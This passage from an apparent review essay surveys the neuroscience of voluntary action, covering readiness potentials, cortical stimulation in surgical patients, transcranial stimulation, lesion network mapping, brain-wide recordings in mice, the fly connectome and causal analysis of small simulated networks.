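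People won about two trials in three when the timing was random, but only about one in three once the computer used their brain activity. In roughly 20% of trials they pressed despite the red light, and in about 15% their calf muscle became active but they stopped before completing the press. In the remaining trials, the light turned red and they didn't move. They might have cancelled a movement, or the computer might have raised a false alarm.

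To separate these possibilities, the researchers had the computer record some predictions silently, leaving the light green. Many silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. When the light turned red that early, people almost never started to move, which suggests they had cancelled the movement. The trials without movement also showed a change in brain rhythms that accompanies preparing to move, while trials with randomly timed red lights did not.

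Schultze-Kraft and colleagues place the point of no return about 200 milliseconds before the movement. *Probing for intentions* discusses work by Matsuhashi and Hallett that puts it at about 130 milliseconds. Both figures include the time a person needs to notice the signal and react, so the brain may not be committed until even later. The experiment shows that the readiness potential doesn't make a movement inevitable, but people who stopped may still have decided to move and then reversed that decision.

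### Predictors and causes

Brain activity can be a cause of a choice even if it predicts the choice poorly. A slight bias toward the left in brain activity seven seconds before a choice could be a cause of it, because on some trials the person would have pressed right without the bias. This could be true even if a classifier that detected the bias was wrong about the choice 43% of the time.

Brain activity can predict a movement without causing it. Suppose the motor cortex sends the finger a command to press a button, and sends a copy of the command to the parietal cortex, where it has no further effect on the movement. A classifier could predict the press from the parietal copy as well as from the original command, or better if the parietal recording had less noise. Only an intervention, such as silencing each group of cells in turn, could show which group caused the press.

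## Stimulating, silencing and damaging the brain

Surgeons are among the few people who can intervene directly on a living human brain. Before they remove a tumour, or the tissue where a patient's seizures start, they often pass small currents through the surrounding cortex to find the parts the patient needs to move and speak. If the patient is awake, she can also tell them what the current feels like.

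### Urges to move

*Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation* (Fried, Katz and colleagues, 1991) describes tests at 299 sites on the inner surface of the hemispheres in 13 people with severe epilepsy. The patients named pictures on flash cards while a current flowed for up to five seconds. The researchers raised the current in small steps and noted the first effect, if any. Stimulation had an effect at 129 sites. At 81 of these the patient moved, often at several joints at once. At 15 sites, across four patients, stimulation produced an urge to move or a sense that a movement was coming.

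One woman reported a "need to do something with right hand" at one site and an "urge to lift right elbow" at another. Where she felt an urge, a stronger current often produced a movement, but not always the one she had felt an urge to make. At one site, 4 milliamps gave her an urge to move her right leg inward, but 5 milliamps rotated her right shoulder, perhaps because the stronger current reached neighbouring cells. At some other sites, raising the current never produced a movement.

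These results suggest that a current in or near the supplementary motor area can be enough to produce an urge, at least in some people. But an urge need not lead to an action. *Investigating the Precise Localization of the Grasping Action in the Mid-Cingulate Cortex* describes five patients in whom doctors stimulated an area just below the supplementary motor area. The current made them grasp things in view, such as the examiner's finger or a pen. After repeated prompting, three of them managed not to hold on, though they still felt a persistent urge to grab and said that their "hand wanted to move".

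In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) produced something closer to an ordinary intention by stimulating the brains of seven patients during surgery. Stimulating the right parietal cortex made patients want to move their left hand, arm or foot, and stimulating the left made them want to move their lips or talk. When asked whether he had moved, a 76-year-old man replied, "No. I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth" (Discover, *Found a part of the brain that makes you want to move*).

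With more current, patients believed they had moved, although electrodes detected no activity in their muscles. Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, quotes one who said: "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" According to Yong, Desmurget's patients spoke, without prompting, of "will", "desire" and "wanting to", whereas the urges that Fried produced in the earlier study felt more like compulsions. This contrast depends on how a few people described an unfamiliar experience.

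The location is uncertain too. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* notes that one of the patients whose parietal cortex was stimulated had a tumour close to the stimulated site, which could have reorganised the cortex there. The study's own magnetic stimulation of the parietal cortex produced no sensation of movement. This is weak evidence against Desmurget and colleagues' finding, because the stimulation lasted half a second instead of four and mostly targeted a different part of the parietal cortex.

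If intentions normally cause movements, it is puzzling that patients with such a strong wish to move stayed still. Perhaps the current produced the feeling of an intention without the brain state that usually drives the muscles. Or perhaps it produced a real intention but disrupted the process that turns intentions into movements. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* (D'Ostilio and Garraux, 2012) also points out that producing an intention with an electrode doesn't rule out that an unconscious decision comes first in ordinary actions.

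### Moving and stopping without noticing

When Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the premotor cortex instead, patients moved their mouths or limbs and firmly denied having done so. One man bent his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but said no when the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything.

People can also mistake a movement caused by an electrode for their own. D'Ostilio and Garraux describe a patient whose head turned when José Delgado stimulated his internal capsule, a bundle of fibres connecting the cortex with lower parts of the nervous system. The patient experienced the movement as spontaneous. The electrode caused the movement in both cases, so whether a movement feels like one's own is an unreliable guide to what started it.

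In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020) tested whether people notice when their intended movement stops. Twelve patients repeatedly manipulated a handle with the right hand during surgery on the left hemisphere. Eight of them said "OK" while the hand was working and "STOP" when they noticed a difficulty.

A current in the premotor cortex could halt the hand completely. In eight of nine such trials, the patients went on saying "OK". A current in the primary somatosensory cortex also halted the hand, but the patients said "STOP" in all ten of those trials. Because premotor stimulation can interfere with speech, the researchers questioned the other four patients just after the current ended. All four said they had carried out the movement.

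Fornia and colleagues think that the premotor cortex helps to compare the movement a person intends with the one that occurs, and that patients reported what they had meant to do because stimulation disrupted this comparison. This could also explain why Desmurget's patients didn't notice their own movements, since they had no intended movement to compare them with. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on 13 premotor stimulations in eight people.

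In the control condition, a current applied to the somatosensory cortex, which receives touch signals from the hand, stopped the hand just as completely. Fornia and colleagues suggest that this happened because the area has direct connections to the hand region of the primary motor cortex. Few researchers would look for the origin of voluntary action in the somatosensory cortex, so stopping a movement by stimulating an area is not enough to show that the movement originates there.

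### Magnetic pulses and the choice of hand

Experimenters can also stimulate the brains of healthy people without opening the skull. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil beside the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, which makes a current flow in the cortex underneath. A strong pulse over the motor cortex makes the opposite hand twitch. A pulse might also change which hand a person chooses to move while the choice still feels free.

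Ammon and Gandevia (1990), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation can influence the selection of motor programmes*, reported that when people received magnetic pulses too weak to cause a movement, they tended to choose one hand, which depended on the direction of the current. Brasil-Neto and colleagues (1992), in *Focal transcranial magnetic stimulation and response bias in a forced-choice task*, found that pulses over the motor cortex made people more likely to choose the hand opposite the stimulated side, though they were unaware of any influence. The bias appeared only when people responded within 200 milliseconds. Pulses over the prefrontal cortex had no such effect.

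Sohn, Kaelin-Lang and Hallett (2003), in *The effect of transcranial magnetic stimulation on movement selection*, identified problems with both experiments. Ammon and Gandevia had included responses made two to five seconds after the pulse, which is late for a direct effect. In the 1992 experiment, participants could tell where the coil was before they chose, which might have influenced their choices. The result also depended on fast responses, which made up only 7% of the trials with motor cortex stimulation.

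Sohn and colleagues fixed a coil over each side of the head and fired the coils in an unpredictable order. For comparison, they fired some pulses into the air at least 5 centimetres from the scalp. Participants chose a hand and moved its index finger as quickly as possible after the click. With weak pulses over the motor cortex, six people chose the hand opposite the coil that fired in 45% of 470 trials, compared with 47% of 464 trials when the pulse went into the air. Among responses faster than 200 milliseconds, the figure was about 45% in both conditions. Stronger pulses made no difference either, and a separate experiment with a large round coil did not reproduce Ammon and Gandevia's result.

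The failed replication is more convincing than the original experiments because it removed an obvious source of bias. But it included only 119 fast responses to weak motor cortex pulses, so it can't rule out a real shift of several percentage points.

Later attempts with other methods have also failed to change people's choices. *Dual hemispheric transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) over primary motor cortex* (2019) found that a weak steady current over the motor cortex did not affect which movement people selected. For a doctoral thesis, Fitzpatrick (2019) applied rapid magnetic pulses to the parietal cortex to suppress its activity before people reached for targets. If the two hands compete for selection, as Cisek hypothesised, suppressing one side should favour the hand that the other side controls. People chose their hands much as they did after sham stimulation. Fitzpatrick,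 Dundon and Valyear (2022), in *Hand choice is unaffected by high frequency continuous theta burst*, also found no effect. These results count against the idea that outside stimulation can easily steer free choices, but they are weaker evidence against competition between the hands, because the pulses may not have suppressed the parietal cortex enough.

### Injuries that remove the drive to act

A stroke or tumour can change voluntary action more drastically than any ethical experiment. People with akinetic mutism are awake but lack the motivation to move or speak. In the accumulator model, they might have too little of the steady input that normally brings activity close to the threshold, but nobody has shown that this is the mechanism.

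In alien limb syndrome, by contrast, a limb makes movements that the person disowns. An affected hand may grab a nearby object and have difficulty releasing it, or even throw it. Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky (2010), in *Alien Hand Syndrome*, scanned a patient whose left hand behaved this way. Unwanted and voluntary movements of the hand involved similar areas, including the primary motor and premotor cortex, but only the unwanted movements came with activity in the right inferior frontal gyrus. The gyrus could have helped to cause these movements or been part of an attempt to stop them. *A Critical Review of Alien Limb-Related Phenomena* notes that the few imaging studies of the syndrome contradict one another and cover different kinds of movement.

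Damage to many parts of the brain can cause either syndrome. *Lesion Network Localization of Free Will* (Darby, Joutsa and colleagues, 2018) collected 28 published cases of akinetic mutism or a milder loss of will and 50 of alien limb. Only 21% of the lesions in the first group were in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe linked to motivation. Others were in the basal ganglia, the thalamus or the brainstem. The alien limb lesions were mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes and in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres.

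Darby and colleagues looked for a common factor using lesion network mapping. They traced each lesion onto a standard brain and used scans of 1,000 healthy people at rest to find the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at that spot. They then overlaid the resulting maps. All 28 lesions in the first group were linked to the anterior cingulate cortex, and 45 of the 50 alien limb lesions were linked to the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the parietal lobe.

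This result would fit the view that no single area starts an action. The damage might disturb one distant region, such as the anterior cingulate, or the drive to act might depend on the whole network. Surgeons sometimes destroy part of the anterior cingulate to treat depression or chronic pain, and these patients lose less of their will than people who have a stroke there. Darby and colleagues suggest that the surgical patients' anterior cingulate may have been working abnormally before the surgery.

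In January 2026, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues challenged the method itself. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* describes their finding that lesion network mapping gives nearly the same map for almost any condition, even for imaginary lesions at random locations. Similarly, if someone picks thirty railway stations at random and, for each one, marks every station that has a direct train to it, the station with the most marks will probably be a major interchange. This wouldn't show that the thirty stations had anything special in common.

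The criticism seems more serious for the drive to act than for alien limb. Van den Heuvel repeatedly found the anterior cingulate in maps for unrelated conditions such as migraine and addiction. The Transmitter does not list the precuneus among the recurring regions, and Darby and colleagues say the part of it they identified has relatively low connectivity with the rest of the brain. They also compared each group with people who had similar physical symptoms. The akinetic mutism lesions had stronger links to the anterior cingulate than 25 lesions that paralysed one side of the body without removing the wish to move.

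Such comparisons are the main defence of the method. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, who co-wrote the 2018 study, reanalysed their data and concluded that the maps do contain information specific to each condition. Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can repair a method that draws every map from the same set of healthy scans. A comparison with paralysis reduces the bias towards well-connected regions but shows only that the two groups of lesions differ. The anterior cingulate might still appear if the researchers compared akinetic mutism with, say, severe apathy or depression. Until the dispute is settled, it's safer to rely on the simpler finding that damage in several places can take away the drive to act.

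### Shifting the time of a movement in rodents

In rodents, researchers can switch chosen groups of neurons on or off for a fraction of a second and repeat the test hundreds of times. Masayoshi Murakami and colleagues (2017) used the task described earlier, in which rats wait for a large reward or settle for a small one. Silencing showed that the rats needed both the medial prefrontal cortex and the secondary motor cortex to perform the task normally, so it didn't distinguish the roles of the two areas. In recordings, neurons in both areas reflected a rat's general tendency to wait for a long or short time, but only neurons in the secondary motor cortex followed the unpredictable variation from one trial to the next. Murakami and colleagues suggest that the randomness enters after the circuits that set the general tendency.

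Allison Hamilos and colleagues (2021) trained mice to lick a spout for a reward once a certain time had passed after a cue. No signal marked the end of the wait. Activity in dopamine neurons rose over the seconds before the lick, and the steeper the rise, the earlier the mice licked. Using light to activate these neurons made the mice lick earlier, and using it to inhibit them made the mice lick later.

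The activation seemed to make a lick more likely at each moment, as a larger steady input would in the accumulator model. It didn't trigger a lick immediately. By the "but for" test, the dopamine signal can be a cause of a lick's timing without being a command to lick. The experiment doesn't show why the signal rises faster on some trials than on others.

In 2025 Zidan Yang, Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues published a more direct test of the circuit that does the timing. Mice again licked after an interval they had to judge for themselves, and activity ramped up before the lick in both the frontal cortex and the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia. Recordings alone could not show which area was keeping time, so the researchers briefly inhibited each one. When they silenced the frontal cortex, its activity quickly recovered to its earlier level afterwards and the ramp continued.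 The lick was late by roughly the length of the interruption, which is like pausing a timer. When they inhibited the striatum, activity in both areas gradually fell, and the ramp then continued from the lower level. This was more like rewinding the timer, because the delay was longer than the interruption.

The frontal cortex could resume from the same point only if another part of the brain had stored the count. Yang and colleagues infer that the striatum is part of the network that adds up input from the frontal cortex over time. This result is relevant to choosing between models of the readiness potential. In the leaky accumulator model, the stored activity would have drained away while the input was off, so the delay should have been longer than the interruption. There was apparently little leak in these mice. But they had learned to aim for a particular interval, so their brains may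 have used a different mechanism from that of someone who presses a button whenever she likes.

A cue can trigger a movement by another route. In a 2022 study, Inagaki and colleagues trained mice to plan a lick to the left or right and hold it back until they heard a sound. The sound activated cells in the midbrain, whose signal reached the motor cortex through the thalamus and switched it from planning to moving. Stimulating this pathway could trigger the lick without the sound. The researchers knew what normally started the movement because they controlled the sound. They have no such known starting point when they study self-initiated movements.

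### Damage that heals and silencing that spreads

Silencing a brain area can disrupt an action that doesn't require that area. Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues showed this in 2015 with rats that had learned a precisely timed pattern of lever presses. Temporarily silencing the motor cortex severely disrupted the pattern, yet rats with permanent damage to the same area recovered the skill without retraining.

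They found the same discrepancy in songbirds and explained it. Temporarily silencing one area involved in song abruptly disturbed a second area, which the bird needs to sing. After permanent damage to the first area, activity in the second returned to normal within days, and so did the song. The temporary silencing had disrupted the song by suddenly depriving the second area of input. An experimenter who had used only this method would have wrongly concluded that the bird needs the first area to sing.

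Something similar may happen in people. When surgeons remove the supplementary motor area on one side, some patients stop speaking and stop moving the opposite side of the body, although their muscles keep their strength. Potgieser, de Jong and colleagues (2014), in *Insights from the supplementary motor area syndrome*, report that these symptoms disappear within weeks to months, leaving only difficulty in alternating movements of the two hands. In the long run, people can act voluntarily without the supplementary motor area on one side, even though many recordings show activity in that area before self-initiated movements.

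The missing tissue may have had a role before the operation even if the patient recovers, because the same area on the other side may take over, much as circuit B would trigger the press if circuit A failed. The connections also matter. *Awake Craniotomy for Gliomas in the Non-Dominant Right Hemisphere* cites a finding that 13% of patients can have permanent deficits if surgeons fail to spare a tract of fibres that starts in the supplementary motor area.

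Stimulation also spreads beyond its target. *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects* examined 19 people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. With the current on, they responded faster but more often failed to hold back when they should have. These changes were related to the extent to which the current reached fibres connecting the nucleus with the supplementary motor area and the area next to it. Someone who considered only the electrode's position might attribute to the nucleus an effect that depends on a much larger loop.

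Electrodes also produce unnatural activity. Fried's electrodes delivered 50 pulses a second to all the cells around them, whereas before a voluntary movement, some neurons in the same region fire faster and others slower. A crude current can be sufficient to cause an urge even if the brain never produces one that way, just as rolling a car down a hill can start it.

*Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* (Armstrong, Sale and Cunnington, 2018) discusses a gentler intervention, in which a weak alternating current through the scalp can synchronize the brain's rhythms with it. If people who were free to move at any time tended to move at a particular point in the current's cycle, the slow fluctuations in brain activity before a movement would probably be helping to time the movement. The experimenters would have to make sure that participants couldn't feel the current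 on their skin, since they might otherwise time their movements to the tingling.

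## Brain-wide recordings and complete wiring maps in animals

Most experiments on voluntary action record from or stimulate only a few parts of the brain. If an action doesn't seem to begin in any of them, it could begin somewhere the researchers didn't look. An overlooked origin has become less likely since researchers recorded from most regions of the mouse brain during a single task and traced the neurons in the whole brain and nerve cord of a fruit fly.

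### A choice recorded across the mouse brain

The mouse recordings come from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration in which 12 laboratories ran the same experiment. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes how 139 mice learned to turn a small wheel with their front paws. A patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and a mouse earned water by turning the wheel to bring the patch to the centre. Some patches were faint, and some were invisible. The mice could still do better than chance when the patch was invisible, because it was on the same side 80% of the time for 20 to 100 trials before the more likely side switched without warning. They chose correctly on 81% of all trials and 59% of those with an invisible patch.

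The laboratories inserted needle-like probes 699 times and picked up 621,733 units in 279 brain areas, though many of these units mixed the signals of several neurons. The main analyses used 62,857 well-isolated neurons from 201 areas. Most recordings used only two probes at a time, so the map combines data from many mice and sessions. Nobody has yet recorded activity across a whole mouse brain during a single choice.

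Signals that distinguished a left patch from a right one reached the visual part of the thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after about 42. They reached parts of the midbrain and hindbrain at 100 to 120 milliseconds. The signal rose and fell quickly in the visual areas but ramped up in the midbrain and hindbrain. Many of the same areas also carried information about the mouse's choice.

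The researchers looked for the choice itself in the last 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved. Some of the earliest choice signals appeared almost simultaneously in part of the thalamus and in several areas of the cortex, including visual ones. Choice signals then appeared in many other areas, and some of the strongest were in the hindbrain. This order is only approximate, because the researchers dated each signal to the moment it reached 70% of its peak, so an area whose signal began early but rose slowly would count as late.

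Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain, though not in most neurons. About 4% of neurons distinguished left choices from right ones after the researchers controlled for the patch and its favoured side. Wheel speed was easier to detect, and a program could decode it from activity in 163 of the 201 areas. But that analysis continued for a second after the wheel began to move, so it included activity caused by the movement.

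Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems produces the behaviour. Recordings can't support a conclusion this strong, because a choice made in one area could spread to the others within a fraction of a second, producing widespread activity. Meshulam and colleagues themselves note that not all the activity before a movement helps to cause it, and that in earlier studies, silencing areas that seemed to be involved in a decision sometimes made little difference to behaviour.

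The task also differs from pressing a button at will because a tone signalled when to respond. The tone sounded when each trial's patch was due, even if the patch was invisible, and the analyses included only trials in which the mouse moved the wheel within two seconds. On trials with an invisible patch, however, nothing on the screen showed the mice which way to turn.

### Expectations from earlier trials

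In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) tried to decode a mouse's expectation about the next patch from brain activity in the half second ending 0.1 seconds before the patch was due. They could do so in 73 of 242 areas, ranging from the first visual relay in the thalamus to motor areas in the hindbrain. When the patch was invisible, mice turned right more often if the decoded expectation leaned to the right.

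The mice seem to have based their expectations on their own recent choices, especially the latest ones, rather than on where the patches had actually appeared. The influence went back five or six trials, so a wrong choice could bias the mouse's choice several trials later. In Soon and colleagues' experiment, a person's previous button press similarly helped to predict the next.

Findling and colleagues also studied how the expectation travels through the brain. They used Granger analysis, which tests whether adding one area's past activity improves predictions of another area's activity made from that second area's own past. The results suggested loops, including from higher areas back to early visual ones. The method is usually called "Granger causality", but it measures prediction. If a third area sent the same signal to two others with different delays, the area that received it first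 would appear to influence the other.

In 65 of 171 sessions, a program could decode the mouse's expectation from video of its body between trials. The signal in the brain remained after the researchers accounted for the posture and eye movements they could measure, so it was not just a by-product of posture.

### Fidgeting before the choice

Small movements make it harder to interpret neural activity before a choice. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, analysed recordings of more than 50,000 neurons in mice that heard high or low tones, waited 1.2 seconds, and then licked left or right. They used high-speed video of each mouse to predict the activity of its neurons. The video explained about 10% of the variation in neural activity in the midbrain and about 18% in the medulla, the lowest part of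 the brainstem, which helps to control the mouth and face.

Wang and colleagues then shifted the video forwards and backwards in time to see when it matched each neuron best. A neuron that helps to produce a movement should match the video of a moment later, while a neuron that senses the movement should match the video of a moment earlier. On average, the areas fell into the expected order:

| Area | Average timing relative to movement |
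|---|---|
| Superior colliculus, motor part (midbrain) | 19.3 ms before |
| Anterolateral motor cortex | 8.7 ms before |
| Motor part of the thalamus | 5.8 ms before |
| Sensory part of the thalamus | 11.6 ms after |
| Somatosensory cortex | 12.8 ms after |

Within each area, though, neurons whose activity preceded the movement were mixed with neurons whose activity followed it. Wang and colleagues say that timing alone can't establish which signals are commands and which are sensations. In rats and mice, cutting the nerve that carries sensation from the whiskers can help separate the two, because it removes the sensory signals and leaves the commands largely intact.

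During the wait, many mice made slight, untrained movements of their jaws or paws. A program could often predict from these movements alone which way a mouse would lick. It scored 0.66 on average in the later part of the tones and the wait, compared with 0.5 for guessing. To separate the choice from the fidgeting, the researchers looked at trials in which the program predicted the wrong side from the video. In the anterolateral motor cortex, neurons whose activity matched the eventual choice outnumbered those whose activity matched the fidgeting by nearly five to one. In the medulla, the two groups were almost equal in number.

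Meshulam and colleagues argue that the choice signals in the International Brain Laboratory's map can't be sensations caused by turning the wheel, because the analysis stopped when the wheel first moved. But a mouse might have tensed a paw or moved its jaw before then. Some of the widespread choice activity could reflect these earlier movements instead of the choice that produced them.

### The wiring of one fly

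Even a perfect recording would not show which neurons connect to which. That requires a connectome, a map of neurons and the synapses through which they signal to each other. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) mapped the brain of an adult female fruit fly together with its nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. They had released the map as a preprint in 2025. They cut the tissue into 7,010 slices, photographed them with an electron microscope, and used software to follow each neuron from slice to slice. A team of 155 people then spent about 39 person-years correcting mistakes.

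The map covers roughly 160,000 neurons, but the researchers have identified the cells on both sides of only 18% of the detected synapses. The connections between known cell types still agree well with those in earlier maps of other flies.

With so many neurons, nobody can judge by eye how strongly one might affect another. Bates and colleagues therefore calculate a score they call influence. The weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

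wᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ / Nᵢ

where cᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, and Nᵢ is the total number of synapses that i receives. They then simulate a constant input to one or more neurons and let it spread:

τ dr/dt = −r + Wr + s

Here r lists the activity of every neuron, W contains all the weights, s is 1 for the stimulated neurons and 0 for the rest, and τ sets the speed. The term −r makes activity fade unless something sustains it. Once the activity stops changing, the left side is zero, which gives

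r = s + Ws + W²s + W³s + …

Ws is the effect through direct connections, W²s is the effect through routes with two connections, and so on. The researchers rescale W so that activity in loops can't grow without limit. The final score is the logarithm of the target's activity plus a constant.

Suppose a touch neuron provides 20% of a motor neuron's synapses. It also provides half the synapses of an intermediate neuron, which in turn provides 30% of the motor neuron's. Leaving out the rescaling and the logarithm, the touch neuron's influence on the motor neuron is

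0.2 + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.35

The calculation treats every connection as positive, even though some neurons inhibit others. If the intermediate neuron were inhibitory, the two routes would mostly cancel, leaving 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05, but the score would not change. Bates and colleagues stress that the scores are no substitute for experiments, and in the preprint they called their inferences "merely predictions".

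### Tracing back from the fly's muscles

Schurger and Uithol imagined a researcher who traced a grasp back from the muscles and found that the paths spread out instead of meeting at an intention. The paths also spread out in the fly's actual wiring, at least over the two steps that Bates and colleagues counted. They analysed 1,031 neurons that act on muscles, glands or internal organs, and found 8,824 neurons that connect directly to these and 16,838 that connect directly to those 8,824.

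In the fly, most groups of motor neurons and other output neurons receive their strongest influence from sensory neurons in the same body part. In the pharynx, for instance, motor neurons cause movements that stimulate sensory neurons, which then influence the motor neurons. Weaker, longer loops connect different body parts. For example, sensory neurons in the crop, which stores food, also influence the pharynx, perhaps to stop the fly from overfilling the crop.

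A signal takes time to travel around these loops, so they don't mean that an action causes itself. But the wiring gives no reason to call any point in a loop the first.

A more promising place to look for commands is the fly's neck, where 1,316 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Bates and colleagues found that most of these neurons can influence several body parts, as can most of the 1,849 ascending neurons, which run from the cord to the brain. Both kinds also have many outputs in both the brain and the cord, so neither carries signals in only one direction. This arrangement is more complicated than the classical view, in which the brain selects an action and the descending neurons transmit the command.

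The researchers sorted these neurons by their connections and linked many of the groups to behaviours such as walking, feeding and escape. Some groups can interrupt others. For example, one descending neuron that responds to a mechanical threat has connections that could stiffen all the legs while suppressing a neuron involved in walking. The links to behaviour are tentative, because earlier studies had established the functions of only about 9% of the ascending and descending neurons.

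By this measure, brain regions for learning and navigation have little influence on the muscles. Bates and colleagues propose that these regions supervise certain actions but are not essential for action in general. They cite findings that disrupting the regions has limited, specific effects on behaviour. The low scores are weaker evidence, because influence falls with the number of connections a signal has to cross, so a region could direct action through other neurons and still score low.

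A wiring map also can't explain a particular action without a record of activity. Before dissecting their fly, the researchers watched it make 582 turns in a Y-shaped maze. It turned right 70% of the time, more than almost any other fly they tested. Its wiring might explain this preference. But the fly had much the same wiring when it turned left, so explaining any one turn also requires knowing what its neurons were doing at the time.

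Similar loops appear in the brain of a fruit fly larva. *The connectome of an insect brain* maps its 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses and reports a highly recurrent network, in which descending neurons send many signals back into the brain.

### Switching on the same neurons

In larvae, researchers can test such connections by switching neurons on. Vogelstein and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Discovery of Brainwide Neural-Behavioral Maps via Multiscale Unsupervised Structure Learning* (2014). They tracked 37,780 larvae from 1,054 genetic lines, using light to activate particular neurons in each line. A program then sorted the larvae's movements without a predefined list of behaviours. According to Medical Xpress (2014), the resulting atlas linked 29 distinguishable activities to the activation of particular circuits.

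These links are causal, because the researchers used light to activate the neurons. But activating the same neurons did not always produce the same behaviour. Activity in those neurons therefore fails List and Menzies' first condition for a difference-making cause, since it can occur without the behaviour following. It could still be an actual cause on a particular occasion, if the larva would not have moved that way without the light.

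The rest of the cause might be the state the larva was already in. *Statistical signature of subtle behavioral changes in large-scale assays* (2025) notes that animals combine sensory input with their internal states, and that the same animal can respond differently to the same stimulus at different times. An atlas of behaviours can't show how much of this variation comes from hidden differences in state and how much from chance.

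### Crayfish that walk without a cue

Crayfish that start walking on their own are a closer parallel to the woman at the table than the mice, which responded to tones, or the larvae, which responded to light. Kagaya and Takahata (2010) recorded neurons in the brain as crayfish began to walk spontaneously, in *Readiness Discharge for Spontaneous Initiation of Walking in Crayfish*. According to Scientific American, in a later experiment they put the animal on a ball that turned only when it walked.

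Some neurons in crayfish began to fire faster more than a second before the animal spontaneously started walking. Kagaya (2012), in the review *Neural circuit mechanisms for controlling voluntary behavior in crayfish*, compares this to the preparatory activity that precedes voluntary actions in vertebrates. The same neurons were silent when walking was induced. They became active before both forward and backward walking, and neurons whose activity depended on the direction became active later. This sequence fits the standard view, in which a general intention comes before the details, better than much of the evidence from mammals does.

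The early activity may not commit the crayfish to walking. Kagaya and Takahata also found one unit that seemed to block the effect of the early neurons, and three that were active when walking stopped. As with Fried's recordings in people, we would need to know how often the early activity rises and no walk follows.

The walk also doesn't seem to originate in the neurons that ramp up. Kagaya and Takahata (2011), in *Sequential Synaptic Excitation and Inhibition Shape Readiness Discharge for Voluntary Behavior*, recorded inside these cells and found that excitatory and then inhibitory signals from other neurons shaped the rise in activity. The cells had not simply become more excitable on their own. Kagaya proposes that the signals come from recurrent circuits, so tracing the walk back another step probably leads to another loop.

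*Self-Organized Criticality Explains* (2022) explains how such a network could produce a ramp by comparing it to a pile of sand. As grains fall, the pile steepens until one more grain can set off an avalanche, but that grain would have done little if the earlier ones had not made the pile unstable. The study compares the ramp in a single crayfish neuron with a sandpile model and with the pooled activity of neurons from other crayfish. A resemblance between these curves is only modest evidence for the sandpile account, because the stochastic accumulator can also produce a gradual ramp.

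## Complete causal analysis of small simulated agents

Researchers who simulate a network small enough to analyse completely can know its wiring, its activity and the exact rule each unit follows, whereas the fly's connectome lacks the activity and the mouse recordings lack the wiring. In *What caused what?*, Larissa Albantakis, William Marshall, Erik Hoel and Giulio Tononi set out a method for finding the actual causes of an event in such a network and measuring their strength. They suggest that this method could help find the causal origin of voluntary actions.

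### Measuring a cause in bits

The method applies to networks whose units update together in steps. It takes an outcome y, such as one unit being on now, and treats every set of units one step earlier as a possible cause x. The causal strength of x is

α = log₂ [ π(x | y) / π(x | y)cut ]

Here π(x | y) is the probability that the earlier units were in state x, given y, if every earlier state was equally likely. The denominator is the same probability after cutting the connections between x and y in the way that loses the least information. If y is the state of a single unit, the only cut separates it from x completely, so the denominator is the probability of x when y is unknown. If y is the state of several units, α measures how much more information about x they give together than separately. The logarithm expresses α in bits, so each doubling of the ratio adds one bit.

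The actual cause is the set with the highest α above zero. If a smaller set within it has the same α, the smaller set is the cause.

An AND gate, for example, turns on only if both of its inputs, A and B, were on:

| What happened | Possible cause | Probability given the output | Probability if the output is unknown | α in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on, B on, gate on | A on | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| | A on and B on | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
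| A on, B off, gate off | A on | 1/3 | 1/2 | −0.585 |
| | B off | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.415 |
| | A on and B off | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.415 |

In the first case, only one of the four possible input states turns the gate on. The joint state therefore scores log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2 bits, which is more than either input scores alone, so the joint state is the cause.

In the second case, three input states leave the gate off, and B is off in two of them. B's being off scores log₂((2/3) / (1/2)), about 0.415 bits. Adding A doesn't raise the score, so B alone is the cause. The score is low even though B's being off guaranteed the result, because the gate is off in three of the four input states.

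The Halpern-Pearl definition counts A and B as two separate causes of the AND gate turning on, whereas this method allows each event only one cause, which can involve several units. If either of two active inputs would have been enough, as with two brain circuits that fire together, the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition treats the two together as the cause. *What caused what?* says the cause is one or the other, but leaves undetermined which one. This is hard to accept, since nothing distinguishes the two inputs. The method partly compensates by listing effects separately, so each input still has an effect on the output.

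Giving all earlier states equal weight is also debatable. Albantakis and her co-authors defend it by arguing that an input's effect when it is on should not depend on how often it is on. But with equal weights, the strength of a cause can depend on states that the network never enters.

### Agents that catch falling blocks

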